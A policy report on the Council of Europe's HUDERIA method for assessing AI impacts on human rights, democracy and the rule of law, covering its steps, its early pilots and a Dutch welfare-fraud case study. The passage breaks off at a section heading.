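# The Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology and hazards from frontier AI

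## What HUDERIA is and how an assessment runs

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an artificial intelligence system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The name is short for "human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment". The Council has 46 member states and is based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, though every EU country belongs to it, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that oversees that convention.

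A team that uses HUDERIA collects facts about an AI system and its context, consults the people it may affect, rates the harms it could cause them and plans how to address those harms. The HUDERIA Methodology, the general text, dates from November 2024. The COBRA Resources, a set of longer question lists, followed a year later, and in April 2026 the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combined the two in one volume. Companies and public bodies can both use the method, and its use is voluntary.

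### The treaty behind it

The Council developed HUDERIA alongside the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI that covers the same three concerns. Work on the treaty began in 2019. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan and Canada. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

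Article 16 of the treaty, as opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024), obliges each party (a state or organisation that the treaty binds) to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of the severity and probability of its impacts. They must apply repeatedly over the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also include testing before first use and attention to the views of people whose rights are at stake. Each party must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law.

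These duties fall on governments, which then choose how to pass them on. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a government can write risk categories into its regulations, give the job of assessment to those who build and run the systems, or combine the two. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it does show what the drafters intended. Under Article 16, they wanted parties to enable a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria" while keeping their freedom over the approach, two aims that are in tension. HUDERIA strongly favours the freedom, as its treatment of ratings will show.

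Under Article 3, the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private actors, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies directly, Ukraine that it will take other measures, and the EU that it will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

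A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters limited the security exception, so the treaty still covers ordinary policing when national security is not at stake, as well as the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Whether the treaty covers a powerful model that a company trains and keeps in-house therefore depends largely on whether testing it could cause such interference. Once the company releases the model, the drafters expected it to comply in principle, including in how the company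 designed and developed it.

None of this is binding yet, because the treaty has not entered into force. It will do so a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, but none had ratified. The most recent signatory was Albania, in June 2026.

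### What standing HUDERIA has

HUDERIA would remain voluntary even with the treaty in force, because it is stand-alone guidance without legal effect. The Council did not intend it as an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention, so a court or government cannot use it to establish what Article 16 means. Parties may use HUDERIA, adapt it, take parts of it or ignore it, provided that they meet their treaty obligations. The preface to the COBRA Resources describes HUDERIA as helpful to parties but not as a means of implementing the treaty. It presents the question lists as a way to "inspire customised approaches", not as best practice or minimum standards, so the number of questions an organisation answers does not show whether it has met a standard.

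The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the COBRA Resources on 5 November 2025. In February 2026 the ministers' deputies "took note" of them, which means they acknowledged the lists without endorsing their contents. That wording comes from the one-sentence decision itself, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026). The April 2026 volume instead states that the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, approved the HUDERIA Model on 25 February 2026, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page also uses the word "approved". The difference matters little in practice, since the lists would not be binding either way, but anyone who cites a line from them as the agreed view of 46 governments is claiming too much.

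HUDERIA grew out of a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote for an earlier Council committee. In 2021 the proposal included a numerical risk index, which the adopted text omits. HUDERIA is also unfinished. When the Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it planned to complete the supporting materials, which together make up the HUDERIA Model, during 2025. By April 2026 only the COBRA Resources were ready. Even these skip a letter, running A, B, C, E, F, because the committee considered a list D and left it out for the time being. Another committee was due to write the guidance on roles and responsibilities and the detailed questions for consulting stakeholders during 2026.

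### Context-based risk analysis

Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) normally comes first, although users may change the order of the elements or carry out only some of them. Its four steps are preliminary scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of impacts and triage.

Scoping is mostly desk research. The team records the system's purpose and main components, where people will use it, how much humans intervene in its operation, and what data it processes and learns from. It also makes a preliminary list of the people the system may affect, with attention to anything that makes them vulnerable, and notes who is responsible for what. The Council recommends that the team include people from several disciplines, some without a technical background.

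The team then collects risk factors. In HUDERIA, a risk factor is a feature of the system or its context that is associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not it causes the harm. COBRA Resources A, B and C list such factors as questions. Resource A covers the setting: the sector, the law that already applies, the number of people the system could reach, and any history of discrimination. Resource B covers design and development, including data quality, security, and how well the model can be explained and tested. Resource C covers deployment, including operator training and the degree of automation. Many of the questions come with a short example. The example for repurposing is a facial recognition system for confirming people's identity that is later used to spot petty criminals at a concert venue. Another entry describes "illusory" oversight, in which a person nominally supervises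 a system that does nearly all the work.

COBRA Resources E lists 17 areas of concern for the mapping step, including privacy, education, property, children, democracy (number 16) and the rule of law (number 17). COBRA Resources F matches each sector it lists with some of these areas, so a team working on border control, for example, can look up where trouble is most likely. For each area that seems relevant, the team describes the possible impacts and how they would differ between groups. The team includes good impacts because a system that hands out benefits can discriminate by leaving some people out.

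List F has sixteen entries under essential services from the private sector, including communication services, finance, and information technology and networks, and none of them points to democracy or the rule of law. Those two areas appear under headings such as law enforcement, courts, elections and media, so a company that relied on list F alone could easily finish its mapping without considering either. List A may prevent this, because three of its questions, on geographical reach, the number of people affected and how long the effects last, each direct the team to areas 16 and 17. A private system's size is therefore the main reason its team would consider democracy and the rule of law.

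The team uses triage to decide whether to continue the assessment. It can stop if it expects the system to have no effect on human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or if the impacts it has found are insignificant or unlikely. It can also stop if it concludes that the system is incompatible with those values and that nobody should build or deploy it. If the impacts are serious but don't make the system incompatible with those values, the team continues to the remaining elements. The Council leaves each user to set the threshold between "insignificant" and "serious".

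At this point the team also faces what the Council calls the "zero questions", which concern whether to build or deploy the system at all. The benefits have to outweigh the risks, and to judge that, the team considers:

- whether AI suits the problem, or whether existing tools and procedures would solve it better, with attention to the extra risk that AI would bring;
- how far the system will meet the needs of the organisation that wants it;
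- how fairly its effects will fall on different groups;
- whether good enough data exist, or could exist, for it to work safely and without harmful bias;
- whether there are enough people and money to keep the known risks in check;
- how others could misuse it, including by deploying it beyond its intended purpose.

The team returns to these questions when it plans its mitigation and knows much more. In one respect they are the strongest part of HUDERIA, because the team can answer "no". They also assume that the organisation is considering one system for one problem and can drop it.

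### Consulting people and rating the impacts

The stakeholder engagement process is optional. It is meant to improve the information used in the ratings by consulting the people the system would affect. The team first identifies which groups have the most at stake and the least say in how the system works. Team members then do what the Council calls a positionality reflection, considering how their own background, training and employer shape what they are likely to notice and miss. Next, they set objectives for the consultation, choose a method that suits the people concerned and carry it out. The Council's suggested criteria include accessibility for vulnerable groups and publication of the findings.

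In the risk and impact assessment, the team considers how each harm it mapped earlier could occur and checks whether it missed any. It then rates the harms on four variables, which it already estimated roughly during COBRA.

*Scale*, which some risk frameworks call gravity, is the seriousness of the expected harm. The team considers who would suffer most, since a wrong decision that merely inconveniences one person may ruin another.

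*Scope* covers the number of people affected, the time frame of the impact, and exposure, which is the proportion of a group that the system harms. If a model for allocating public benefits goes wrong, poorer people may have high exposure because so many of them depend on those benefits. Under scope, the Council also asks "big picture" questions about whether the system could contribute to wider harm when it operates alongside other systems with a similar function. Of HUDERIA's variables, these questions come closest to covering harm that no single system causes.

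*Reversibility* is how fully affected persons can return to their previous situation, or an equivalent one, and how much effort that would take. It also varies between groups, because people with less money or support usually find it harder to recover.

*Probability* is the likelihood that the harm will occur. A team may estimate it from data, expert judgment or both. According to the Methodology, the level of probability generally depends on the kind, quantity and quality of information indicating that the risk is likely to materialise. There may be very little such information for a hazard that has never occurred, and the Methodology has no rule for that case.

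Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. Probability stands apart from it.

A team rates the four variables separately for each impact, area of concern and affected group, rather than rating the AI system as a whole. The number of ratings grows quickly. If a team finds three possible impacts and four groups that might suffer each of them, it has twelve combinations to rate. If one of the impacts touches two areas of concern, such as privacy and equality, there are four more combinations. With four variables for each of the sixteen, the total is 64 ratings. This detail prevents a grave harm to a small group from being hidden in an average over everybody else. However, each rating has to be attached to a group, and it isn't obvious which group that is when the independence of the courts is at risk.

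HUDERIA lets users choose how to turn dozens of ratings into a decision. The Methodology names the variables but prescribes no score, weights or formula. It suggests that users consider adopting a method of combining the variables, such as a quantitative formula, a risk matrix or qualitative rules. On human rights, it suggests that the method may take account of both grave harms to few people and slight harms to many. On democracy and the rule of law, the method may take account of wide and long-lasting effects "on persons, institutions and society in general". This last suggestion brings institutions into the rating in their own right, but like the others it is optional.

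The choice of method can change which harm a team deals with first. Suppose two possible harms are scored on an invented scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is worst and a 4 for reversibility means the harm is permanent. Harm X is very grave and permanent but improbable and would hit few people, so it scores 4 for scale, 1 for scope, 4 for reversibility and 1 for probability. Harm Y is milder and fairly easy to undo but widespread and almost certain, so it scores 2, 4, 2 and 4. A team that multiplies the scores gets 16 for X and 64 for Y, and deals with Y first. A team that gives priority to any grave and permanent harm, however improbable, deals with X first. Both teams have followed HUDERIA. For hazards of very low probability and very high severity, the user's choice of method may well matter more than anything in the question lists.

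### Mitigation and review

The last element is the mitigation plan. The team looks at how the harms depend on one another, sets priorities by their relative severity and probability, checks what the law already requires, and then chooses its measures with the help of a "mitigation hierarchy". This has four levels, from most to least preferred:

1. Avoid: change the design, the development or the deployment at the outset so that the harm does not arise.
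2. Mitigate: make changes that keep the harm as small as possible.
3. Restore: bring affected persons back to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.
4. Compensate: pay them, or make it up to them in another way, when nothing else is possible or effective.

Before release, no harm has happened yet, so only the top two levels are of much use. Restoring and compensating become relevant once the system is running, often alongside the others, as when an organisation helps people it has already harmed while it repairs the fault. Where appropriate, the plan also sets up ways for people to complain and obtain a remedy, which requires giving them information they can understand and use. The final product is a record of each area of concern, the impacts found, the result of the assessment, the chosen response and the names of those responsible.

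HUDERIA then repeats the process through iterative review until the system goes out of service. A review may become necessary when developers change the model or connect it to something new, when a security hole turns up, or when somebody suffers harm. Changes around the system can also call for one, such as a new law, a different way of recording data, or a shift in how people behave. The Council advises more frequent reviews in fast-moving fields but leaves the timetable and triggers to HUDERIA's users.

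### A hiring tool from start to finish

One example in the COBRA Resources is a regional employment agency that uses a machine-learning classifier to filter and rank applicants for short-term public-sector contracts, about 10,000 of them a year. The Council's example ends there. The continuation below, including its findings, is invented.

During scoping, the agency records that the tool learns from ten years of the agency's own hiring decisions and that recruiters will read only the top fifth of each ranking. The risk factors are easy to identify. List A includes recruitment for public service as a function with a high impact in any sector, and 10,000 applicants is a "moderate" number by its standards. The obvious worry is that the tool will reproduce any discrimination in the agency's past decisions, as a screening tool described in list A did with its hiring data. Using list C, the agency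 also notes that recruiters provide little oversight because they never see four fifths of the applications.

List F links public employment to six areas of concern, and the team decides that three of them matter: privacy, equality and non-discrimination, and labour and employment. (For the same tool in a private company, list F would suggest a somewhat different set that includes education but not health.) The zero questions lead to a debate over whether two more recruiters and a standard form could do the job. The agency decides that they could not, given the volume, and after triage the tool goes on to the full assessment.

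The team then talks to jobseekers, a disability organisation and the recruiters. It learns that many people with long illnesses leave the dates of their past jobs blank, and that the tool treats a blank as a gap in employment. This information was not in the team's files. Some of the resulting ratings look like this.

| Possible impact | Area of concern | Affected group | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
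|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rank because of a career gap | Equality and non-discrimination | Parents returning to work | Serious | Several hundred a year | Fair: new contracts come up every month | High |
| Low rank because of a career gap | Equality and non-discrimination | People with long illnesses | Very serious | About a hundred a year | Poor: they get few other offers | High |
| Rejection that nobody can explain | Labour and employment | All rejected applicants | Moderate | Thousands a year | Good: staff can reread the file | High |
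| Leak of personal data | Privacy and data protection | All applicants | Moderate | Up to 10,000 a year | Poor: nobody can recall leaked data | Low |

The top two rows concern the same fault in the same tool. They differ because the team rates each group separately. A single row for "applicants with career gaps" would have hidden the worst-affected group.

The agency sets its own rule for combining the ratings, which is to put any very serious harm that is hard to reverse first. It avoids the main problem by removing employment dates from the data and retraining the tool. It mitigates what remains by having recruiters read a random sample of the low-ranked applications every month. Rejected applicants receive a short explanation and can ask for a person to look again. If the agency finds a mistake, it puts the applicant into the next round as a form of restoration. A year later, the agency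 wants to use the tool for permanent posts. Missing out on a permanent job is a bigger loss than missing out on a three-month contract, so the old ratings no longer hold and the team reopens the assessment.

HUDERIA works well on a case like this because one organisation controls the tool, the tool has a single purpose, and the team can identify the people at risk and ask them. Past decisions also give a fair idea of how often things go wrong, and somebody can correct the errors when they happen.

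### Frontier models and larger hazards

A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose of this kind. It can do many tasks, and other companies build it into products that its developer may never hear about. Models at or near the limit of current capability are known as frontier models, and the worries about them go well beyond unfair decisions. Some are about systemic hazards, which are possible harms to institutions or society that arise from many uses or many systems together and amount to more than the sum of the harms to identifiable people. For example, the public might no longer be able to tell which political messages come from real citizens. Others are about catastrophic hazards, which are events that could kill or disempower very large numbers of people, often with a low or unknown probability.

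An assessor who applies HUDERIA to such a model has the same tools as the employment agency: 17 areas of concern (including democracy and the rule of law) and ratings of scale, scope, reversibility and probability for each affected group. Six cases and comparisons can test whether these tools capture systemic or catastrophic hazards, and whether an assessor who found one would rate it nearly as important as it is. They begin with a welfare fraud model in the Netherlands and extend to an engineered pandemic and an AI-assisted seizure of power.

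## The first trials of HUDERIA

The only documented use of HUDERIA on real products is a pilot with companies in Ukraine. The Council of Europe has also taught the method at an academy in Strasbourg and a workshop in Bucharest, and held two meetings with technical experts. Nobody appears to have published a completed assessment from any of these. This section can therefore describe who tried HUDERIA and how they got on with it, but not which harms it helped them find.

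### Start-ups in Ukraine

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation opened its pilot with a national webinar in September 2024, two months before the Council adopted the HUDERIA Methodology. The fullest account is *From Treaty to Practice*, by David Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk. Leslie, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, helped to develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister, so neither is a neutral observer.

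The ministry gave each company a mentor with a legal focus. The products were a video analytics platform, assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a career-planning tool, a fitness app that uses computer vision, a tool that fills in doctors' reports, and a platform for open-source intelligence (analysing publicly available information). At the participants' request, the organisers added an introductory talk on human rights.

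Leslie and Klymchuk describe a process that covered all four elements of HUDERIA and included a summary report to document the decisions. They don't report how many companies completed it, whom the companies consulted, how they rated harms or what they changed in their products as a result. The pilot ended before the Council adopted the COBRA Resources in November 2025, so the companies had at most drafts of the question lists.

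Participants asked for a tool or guidance for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act alongside HUDERIA, basic training in human rights, and more concrete examples to help them judge how severe a harm would be for each group of people. The last request matters most for larger hazards. These companies evidently found severity hard to judge even though they had a mentor and were assessing fairly ordinary products. A team rating an unprecedented catastrophe would have even less to base its judgment on.

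In August 2025, the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its sandbox for AI and blockchain start-ups, which gives companies expert advice while they test their products. The head of the sandbox, Olha Osinska, presented the pilot to the Committee on Artificial Intelligence that November. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), the Italian delegation asked what public authorities gain from a sandbox. Ukraine replied that regulators learn which problems companies run into and can adjust policy accordingly. Specialists from the relevant ministries, including health and education, take part directly.

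The sandbox has a team of 25, including eleven lawyers and six experts in AI and blockchain, according to *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. The ministry lists HUDERIA among the sandbox's legal services, alongside audits of personal data, intellectual property and compliance with the AI Act. In *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox*, the ministry also announced that one company had finished testing. Because HUDERIA is only one of the services offered, the company may have finished without a HUDERIA assessment.

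Confidentiality probably explains why no assessments are public. The sandbox's experts sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox*, and the ministry promises to protect sensitive product information. Start-ups would be unlikely to join without these protections. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether an assessment missed something, or whether two teams would have rated the same product the same way.

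The Council is now leading a larger project with the Ukrainian ministry and Moldova's ministry for economic development and digitalisation. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* calls it the "first large-scale national application of HUDERIA". Most of its products are still to come, including simplified assessment tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with evaluations. In May 2026 the Council was still looking for experts to make them. Its call for bids, *Sandbox for AI and blockchain startups* (2026), asked for one group to adapt HUDERIA to Ukraine and support pilot assessments, and another to build the online tool.

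### Training events and expert meetings

The first HUDERIA Academy took place in Strasbourg on 16–18 June 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), about 90 people attended, including technologists, civil society representatives, and staff of justice ministries, ombudsperson institutions, data protection authorities, security services and national parliaments. The trainers taught through examples and exercises, but the Council has not identified the systems they used. It reported that first reactions were positive and that several delegations were new to the methodology. Positive reactions from newcomers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the assessments these people would go on to write.

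The first HUDERIA Platform followed on 19–20 June. The Council planned it for 20 to 25 technical experts and wanted people who build and deploy AI to say directly how practical HUDERIA was. Leslie and Klymchuk mention a separate session with private companies around the time of the Academy, which was apparently the same event. It was meant to test whether HUDERIA was usable, relevant to the companies' operations and compatible with other requirements. The companies' conclusions are not public.

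In September 2025 Morgan Briggs of the Alan Turing Institute took part in a pilot training workshop on cybercrime in Bucharest, which she described to the Committee on Artificial Intelligence two months later. Participants worked through one case-study scenario and looked for risk factors in data collection, the model's behaviour and dealings with stakeholders, which is mainly the work of context-based risk analysis. Briggs stressed the value of learning by practice. The Council of Europe does not list the participants or describe the scenario, so it is unclear whether the imagined system was a tool for investigators, a tool for criminals or something else. An AI model that helps criminals break into networks would have been much closer to the hazards of frontier models than software that helps the police sort evidence.

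The second Platform met in Strasbourg on 12–13 February 2026, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The experts discussed the COBRA Resources, including the risk factors and areas of concern. They also discussed how the question lists would fit into an organisation's workflow, who should do what, and how people could complain. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* lists these topics but doesn't mention anyone assessing a system, so the meeting was more a review of the question lists than a trial of them.

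Two specialised academies were due later in 2026. The Council prepared one on health with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and Council of Europe health officials expected it in September. The other, for local government, was planned for Paris on 17–19 November. The Council's *Challenge your use of AI in local and regional government* invited 20 authorities to send one elected official and one staff member each, and to apply HUDERIA to an "emblematic" use of AI. One aim was to learn how local authorities might need to customise the method, according to the Council's *HUDERIA Local Authorities*. Web searches found no report of either academy's results.

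There may be other uses that nobody has written up. In April 2026, several civil society organisations applying for observer status at the Council's new technology committee mentioned HUDERIA as a model that they use, implement or draw inspiration from. The committee's minutes, the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026), do not name these organisations, and "draw inspiration from" is vague.

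### The unfinished parts

That new committee is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET). It took over when the mandate of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence ended in December 2025 and kept the same chair, Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain. At its first plenary, on 15–17 April 2026, CDNET divided the work on the HUDERIA Model into five components.

| Component | Subject | Position after the April plenary |
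|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context-based risk analysis and stakeholder engagement | COBRA Resources complete; engagement draft under revision |
| 2 | Roles and responsibilities over the life of an AI project | Draft in preparation, for adoption in October |
| 3 | Guidelines for procurement | New working group |
| 4 | Report on interoperability clauses | New working group |
| 5 | Templates and workflow | On hold until the other parts advance |

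Some of this could matter for frontier models. In the debate on stakeholder engagement, members asked for more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly. A company that consults only its own users can easily overlook these people, who could be most of the population in the case of a general-purpose model. Members also disagreed somewhat about how much the guidance should focus on the distinctive features of AI rather than stay generic.

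The component on roles could settle who carries out the assessment when one company trains a model and hundreds of others build products on it. The developer knows what the model can do, while the other companies know who will use it and for what. In April the members asked for clear responsibility throughout a system's life. They also wanted HUDERIA to be practical for small and medium-sized companies, which is understandable given who took part in the Ukrainian pilot. However, a method simple enough for a ten-person start-up may not be thorough enough for a frontier laboratory.

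Procurement guidelines would help public bodies that buy AI systems. The interoperability report concerns how HUDERIA fits with other rules and methods, though in April the committee was still discussing what "interoperability" should mean. The Ukrainian companies' request for help with the AI Act falls under interoperability. No component is dedicated to their request for worked examples of severity. The templates might supply some, but the committee postponed them.

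The online tool is a separate project. In November 2025 the Council's secretariat proposed a feasibility study, and delegations supported further work. By April 2026 the committee was discussing a "potential" tool that would make the question lists interactive and work with existing software. Such a tool should make HUDERIA quicker to use, but its effect on the quality of assessments depends on what it prompts people to consider. If it steers them by sector, it could repeat the gap in COBRA Resources F, which does not point information technology companies to democracy or the rule of law.

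The CDNET's programme also includes a study of trends in the use of AI that raise particular issues for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, followed by a report on the Council's long-term strategy. In April, members' interests included quantum technologies, neurotechnology, AI companions, online hate speech, robotics and autonomous tools. The interests listed in the minutes do not include frontier models or catastrophic hazards by name, although autonomous tools are a related topic. The committee had not yet decided whether to cover only AI or other new technologies as well.

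The working groups on procurement and interoperability both met online in June 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) provisionally scheduled a second procurement meeting for September. The CDNET's second plenary was due on 21–23 October, when the committee was to consider adopting the component on roles. Several web and news searches found no public record of its decisions, and on 12 November the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* listed the plenary without any outcome. The minutes of the previous two plenaries, one of them held by the old committee, are dated six to eight weeks after the meetings, so the October minutes would normally appear in December. It is not yet known whether the committee adopted the guidance on roles, changed it or postponed it. The next plenary is on 6–8 April 2027.

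### What the trials can and cannot show

No public account describes a trial of HUDERIA on a general-purpose or frontier model. The Council's committee minutes, event notices and project pages don't describe one, and neither does Leslie and Klymchuk's article. Some of the Ukrainian products may well run on another company's general-purpose model, which is a common way to build a tool that fills in medical reports. Even then, the start-up would have assessed its own product, not everything else the underlying model could do. Unpublished assessments in the sandbox might differ, but nothing suggests that they do.

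The same sources record no impact on democracy or the rule of law as such. The Ukrainian pilot included two technologies with obvious potential for such an impact, video analytics and open-source intelligence. Both can help an authority watch journalists or protesters, which would harm the press and political opposition as well as the people watched. The mentors may have raised this and the companies may have dealt with it. But the subtitle of Leslie and Klymchuk's article calls HUDERIA a "human rights impact assessment", and the Ukrainian ministry advertises it in the same words. That may be shorthand, since Leslie and Klymchuk refer elsewhere to effects on the rule of law. It would be a pity if users took it literally, though, because HUDERIA differs from an ordinary human rights assessment by also covering democracy and the rule of law.

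Pilots and workshops can test usability, that is, whether people understand the questions, how much help they need and where they get stuck. The Ukrainian pilot did this well enough to produce specific requests, and the Council would have learned much less by circulating the text for comments. Small companies and local authorities are also sensible places to start, because they have few specialists and will abandon a method that is too laborious.

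Trials on a handful of ordinary products can hardly show whether HUDERIA catches rare hazards. If one product in a hundred carried a grave hazard, a random sample of six would have about a 94% chance of containing none, so a perfect method and a useless one would usually give the same result. Start-ups that volunteer for a sandbox are also not a random sample, and their products probably carry fewer such hazards than the most capable models do.

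Society-wide hazards are even harder to catch in this way, because they may not be visible in any single product. A start-up with a career-planning tool can check its own advice for bias, but it cannot easily tell what happens to the labour market when twenty similar tools all steer people towards the same jobs. HUDERIA's "big picture" questions cover systems that operate side by side, but a small company has little information to answer them, and its mentor may not have much more.

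A proper test of detection would need cases with known answers. The organisers could describe several systems, hide a serious hazard in some of the descriptions and give them to teams working separately. They could then record how many teams found each hazard, how they rated it and how often they raised false alarms. This would require little change to the format of the Bucharest workshop, which already used a scenario. There is no sign that anyone has run such a test. Past failures are the nearest substitute because their outcomes are known, although hindsight makes it easy to credit a method with finding hazards that everyone now knows about. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good first case.

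## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: what the rule-of-law dimension adds

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats and ordered many of them to pay back years of childcare benefit. It used a machine-learning model to choose some of the applications it checked. The government resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021.

The case is a good test of HUDERIA because it involved two kinds of failure. The tax authority treated families unfairly, which any adequate human rights assessment should identify. Senior officials, parliament and the highest administrative court then let this continue for years, a failure that falls under area of concern 17, the rule of law.

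### The benefit and the model

About 583,000 households receive childcare benefit, according to the July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes how the scheme worked. The speaker of the Dutch lower house requested the opinion, which takes many of its facts from a 2020 parliamentary inquiry called "Unprecedented injustice".

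Under a 2005 law, parents estimated their childcare costs for the coming year and received an advance with hardly any checks. They had to pay part of the cost themselves and keep bank statements to prove it. The tax authority checked their claims later, sometimes years later. If parents could not prove some of the hours or some of their own contribution, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit, even if they had acted in good faith. Some families had received about €30,000 a year, and the authority could go back five years, so a small gap in the paperwork could lead to a very large debt.

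In 2013 the public learned that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register in the Netherlands, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and then go home. The tax authority responded to the outcry by setting up a team to fight organised fraud. In its best-known case, the team investigated a childminding agency, and the authority stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents. The team assumed that 80% of recipients were "bad", but it found no fraud.

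The model also dates from 2013. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. It gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, and caseworkers manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores in each monthly run. They could not see which indicators had produced the score. A high score could delay payment, and the parents usually had to send in documents. The director of the benefits department told investigators that the model was meant to catch mistakes early and so spare parents large repayments later.

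One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. People with a second nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Being foreign raised the score but could not make it high by itself. The surviving records show this indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority says its use began in 2013. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the practice discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the model did not consider. The tax authority dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer improved the predictions.

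The tax authority also used nationality outside the model. Staff looking for organised fraud searched applications by nationality, and in two investigations they requested the details of every applicant of a particular nationality. The tax authority had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful processing.

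The model's role is easy to overstate. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent about 1,200 a year to caseworkers, far too few to account for everyone who later sought compensation. Many families must have come under suspicion in other ways, and the repayment rule created the debts that ruined them.

### The harm and the compensation

Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence. The parliamentary inquiry reported that 94% of these labels were unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, had not recorded their reasons or had not explained them to the parents. Besides debt, thousands of families suffered relationship, psychological and physical problems, according to the legal commentary website Verfassungsblog (2021).

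More than 69,000 people have applied for compensation, and officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Not every applicant qualifies as a victim. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000 after a full assessment, the government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. The total budget is €11.3 billion, or about €164,000 per application, but it also covers help from local councils and schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives. The government aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, eight years after the courts changed course.

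### How the safeguards failed

As early as 2009, the State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, advised officials to give a lower benefit to parents who had not paid their share, and then to assess each case individually. The tax authority instead chose the stricter reading of the law. Caseworkers later warned about the effects, but senior managers either did not hear the warnings or ignored them. Parents who wanted an explanation had to ring a call centre, and from 2013 internal instructions apparently told staff not to help them.

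In 2017 the tax authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, described the problems in an internal memo. Officials did not add it to the file as they should have, and in 2019 they left it out of the factsheets they prepared for the responsible state secretary. Parliament received the full text only in December 2020. Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of compensation and in that role signed a progress report by the Ministerie van Financiën (2026).

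Parliament had passed the 2005 law without a workable hardship clause, despite a warning from the Council of State, which advises on bills. By September 2014 members had information about the high repayments. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. Yet only a few members pursued the matter before 2019. People interviewed by the Venice Commission blamed coalition politics, saying that majorities were narrow and parties strongly discouraged their members from criticising the government. The government also misinformed parliament several times and withheld documents, saying they contained officials' personal opinions.

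The data protection authority received wrong information too. In July 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks and that it held no data on second nationalities. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department admitted that these statements were incorrect or incomplete.

Some parents won their cases in the lower courts. The tax authority then appealed to the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, which upheld the all-or-nothing rule from 2012 until October 2019. Dutch administrative law has a general principle of proportionality, under which a decision must not harm people out of proportion to its purpose, but the court held that the benefits law left no room for it. The court also held that the European Convention on Human Rights' protections of fair trials (Article 6) and property (Article 1 of Protocol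 No. 1) did not apply. It reasoned that the property protection did not apply because parents could not count on keeping an advance. The tax authority seems to have left its general instructions out of the files it gave to the courts, so judges may not have known how systematic the policy was.

On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position, citing the number of similar cases and the severity of the financial consequences. The law's wording had not changed, so the strict reading had never been the only possible one. Two years later the head of the data protection authority accused the court of discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

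### An assessment in 2013

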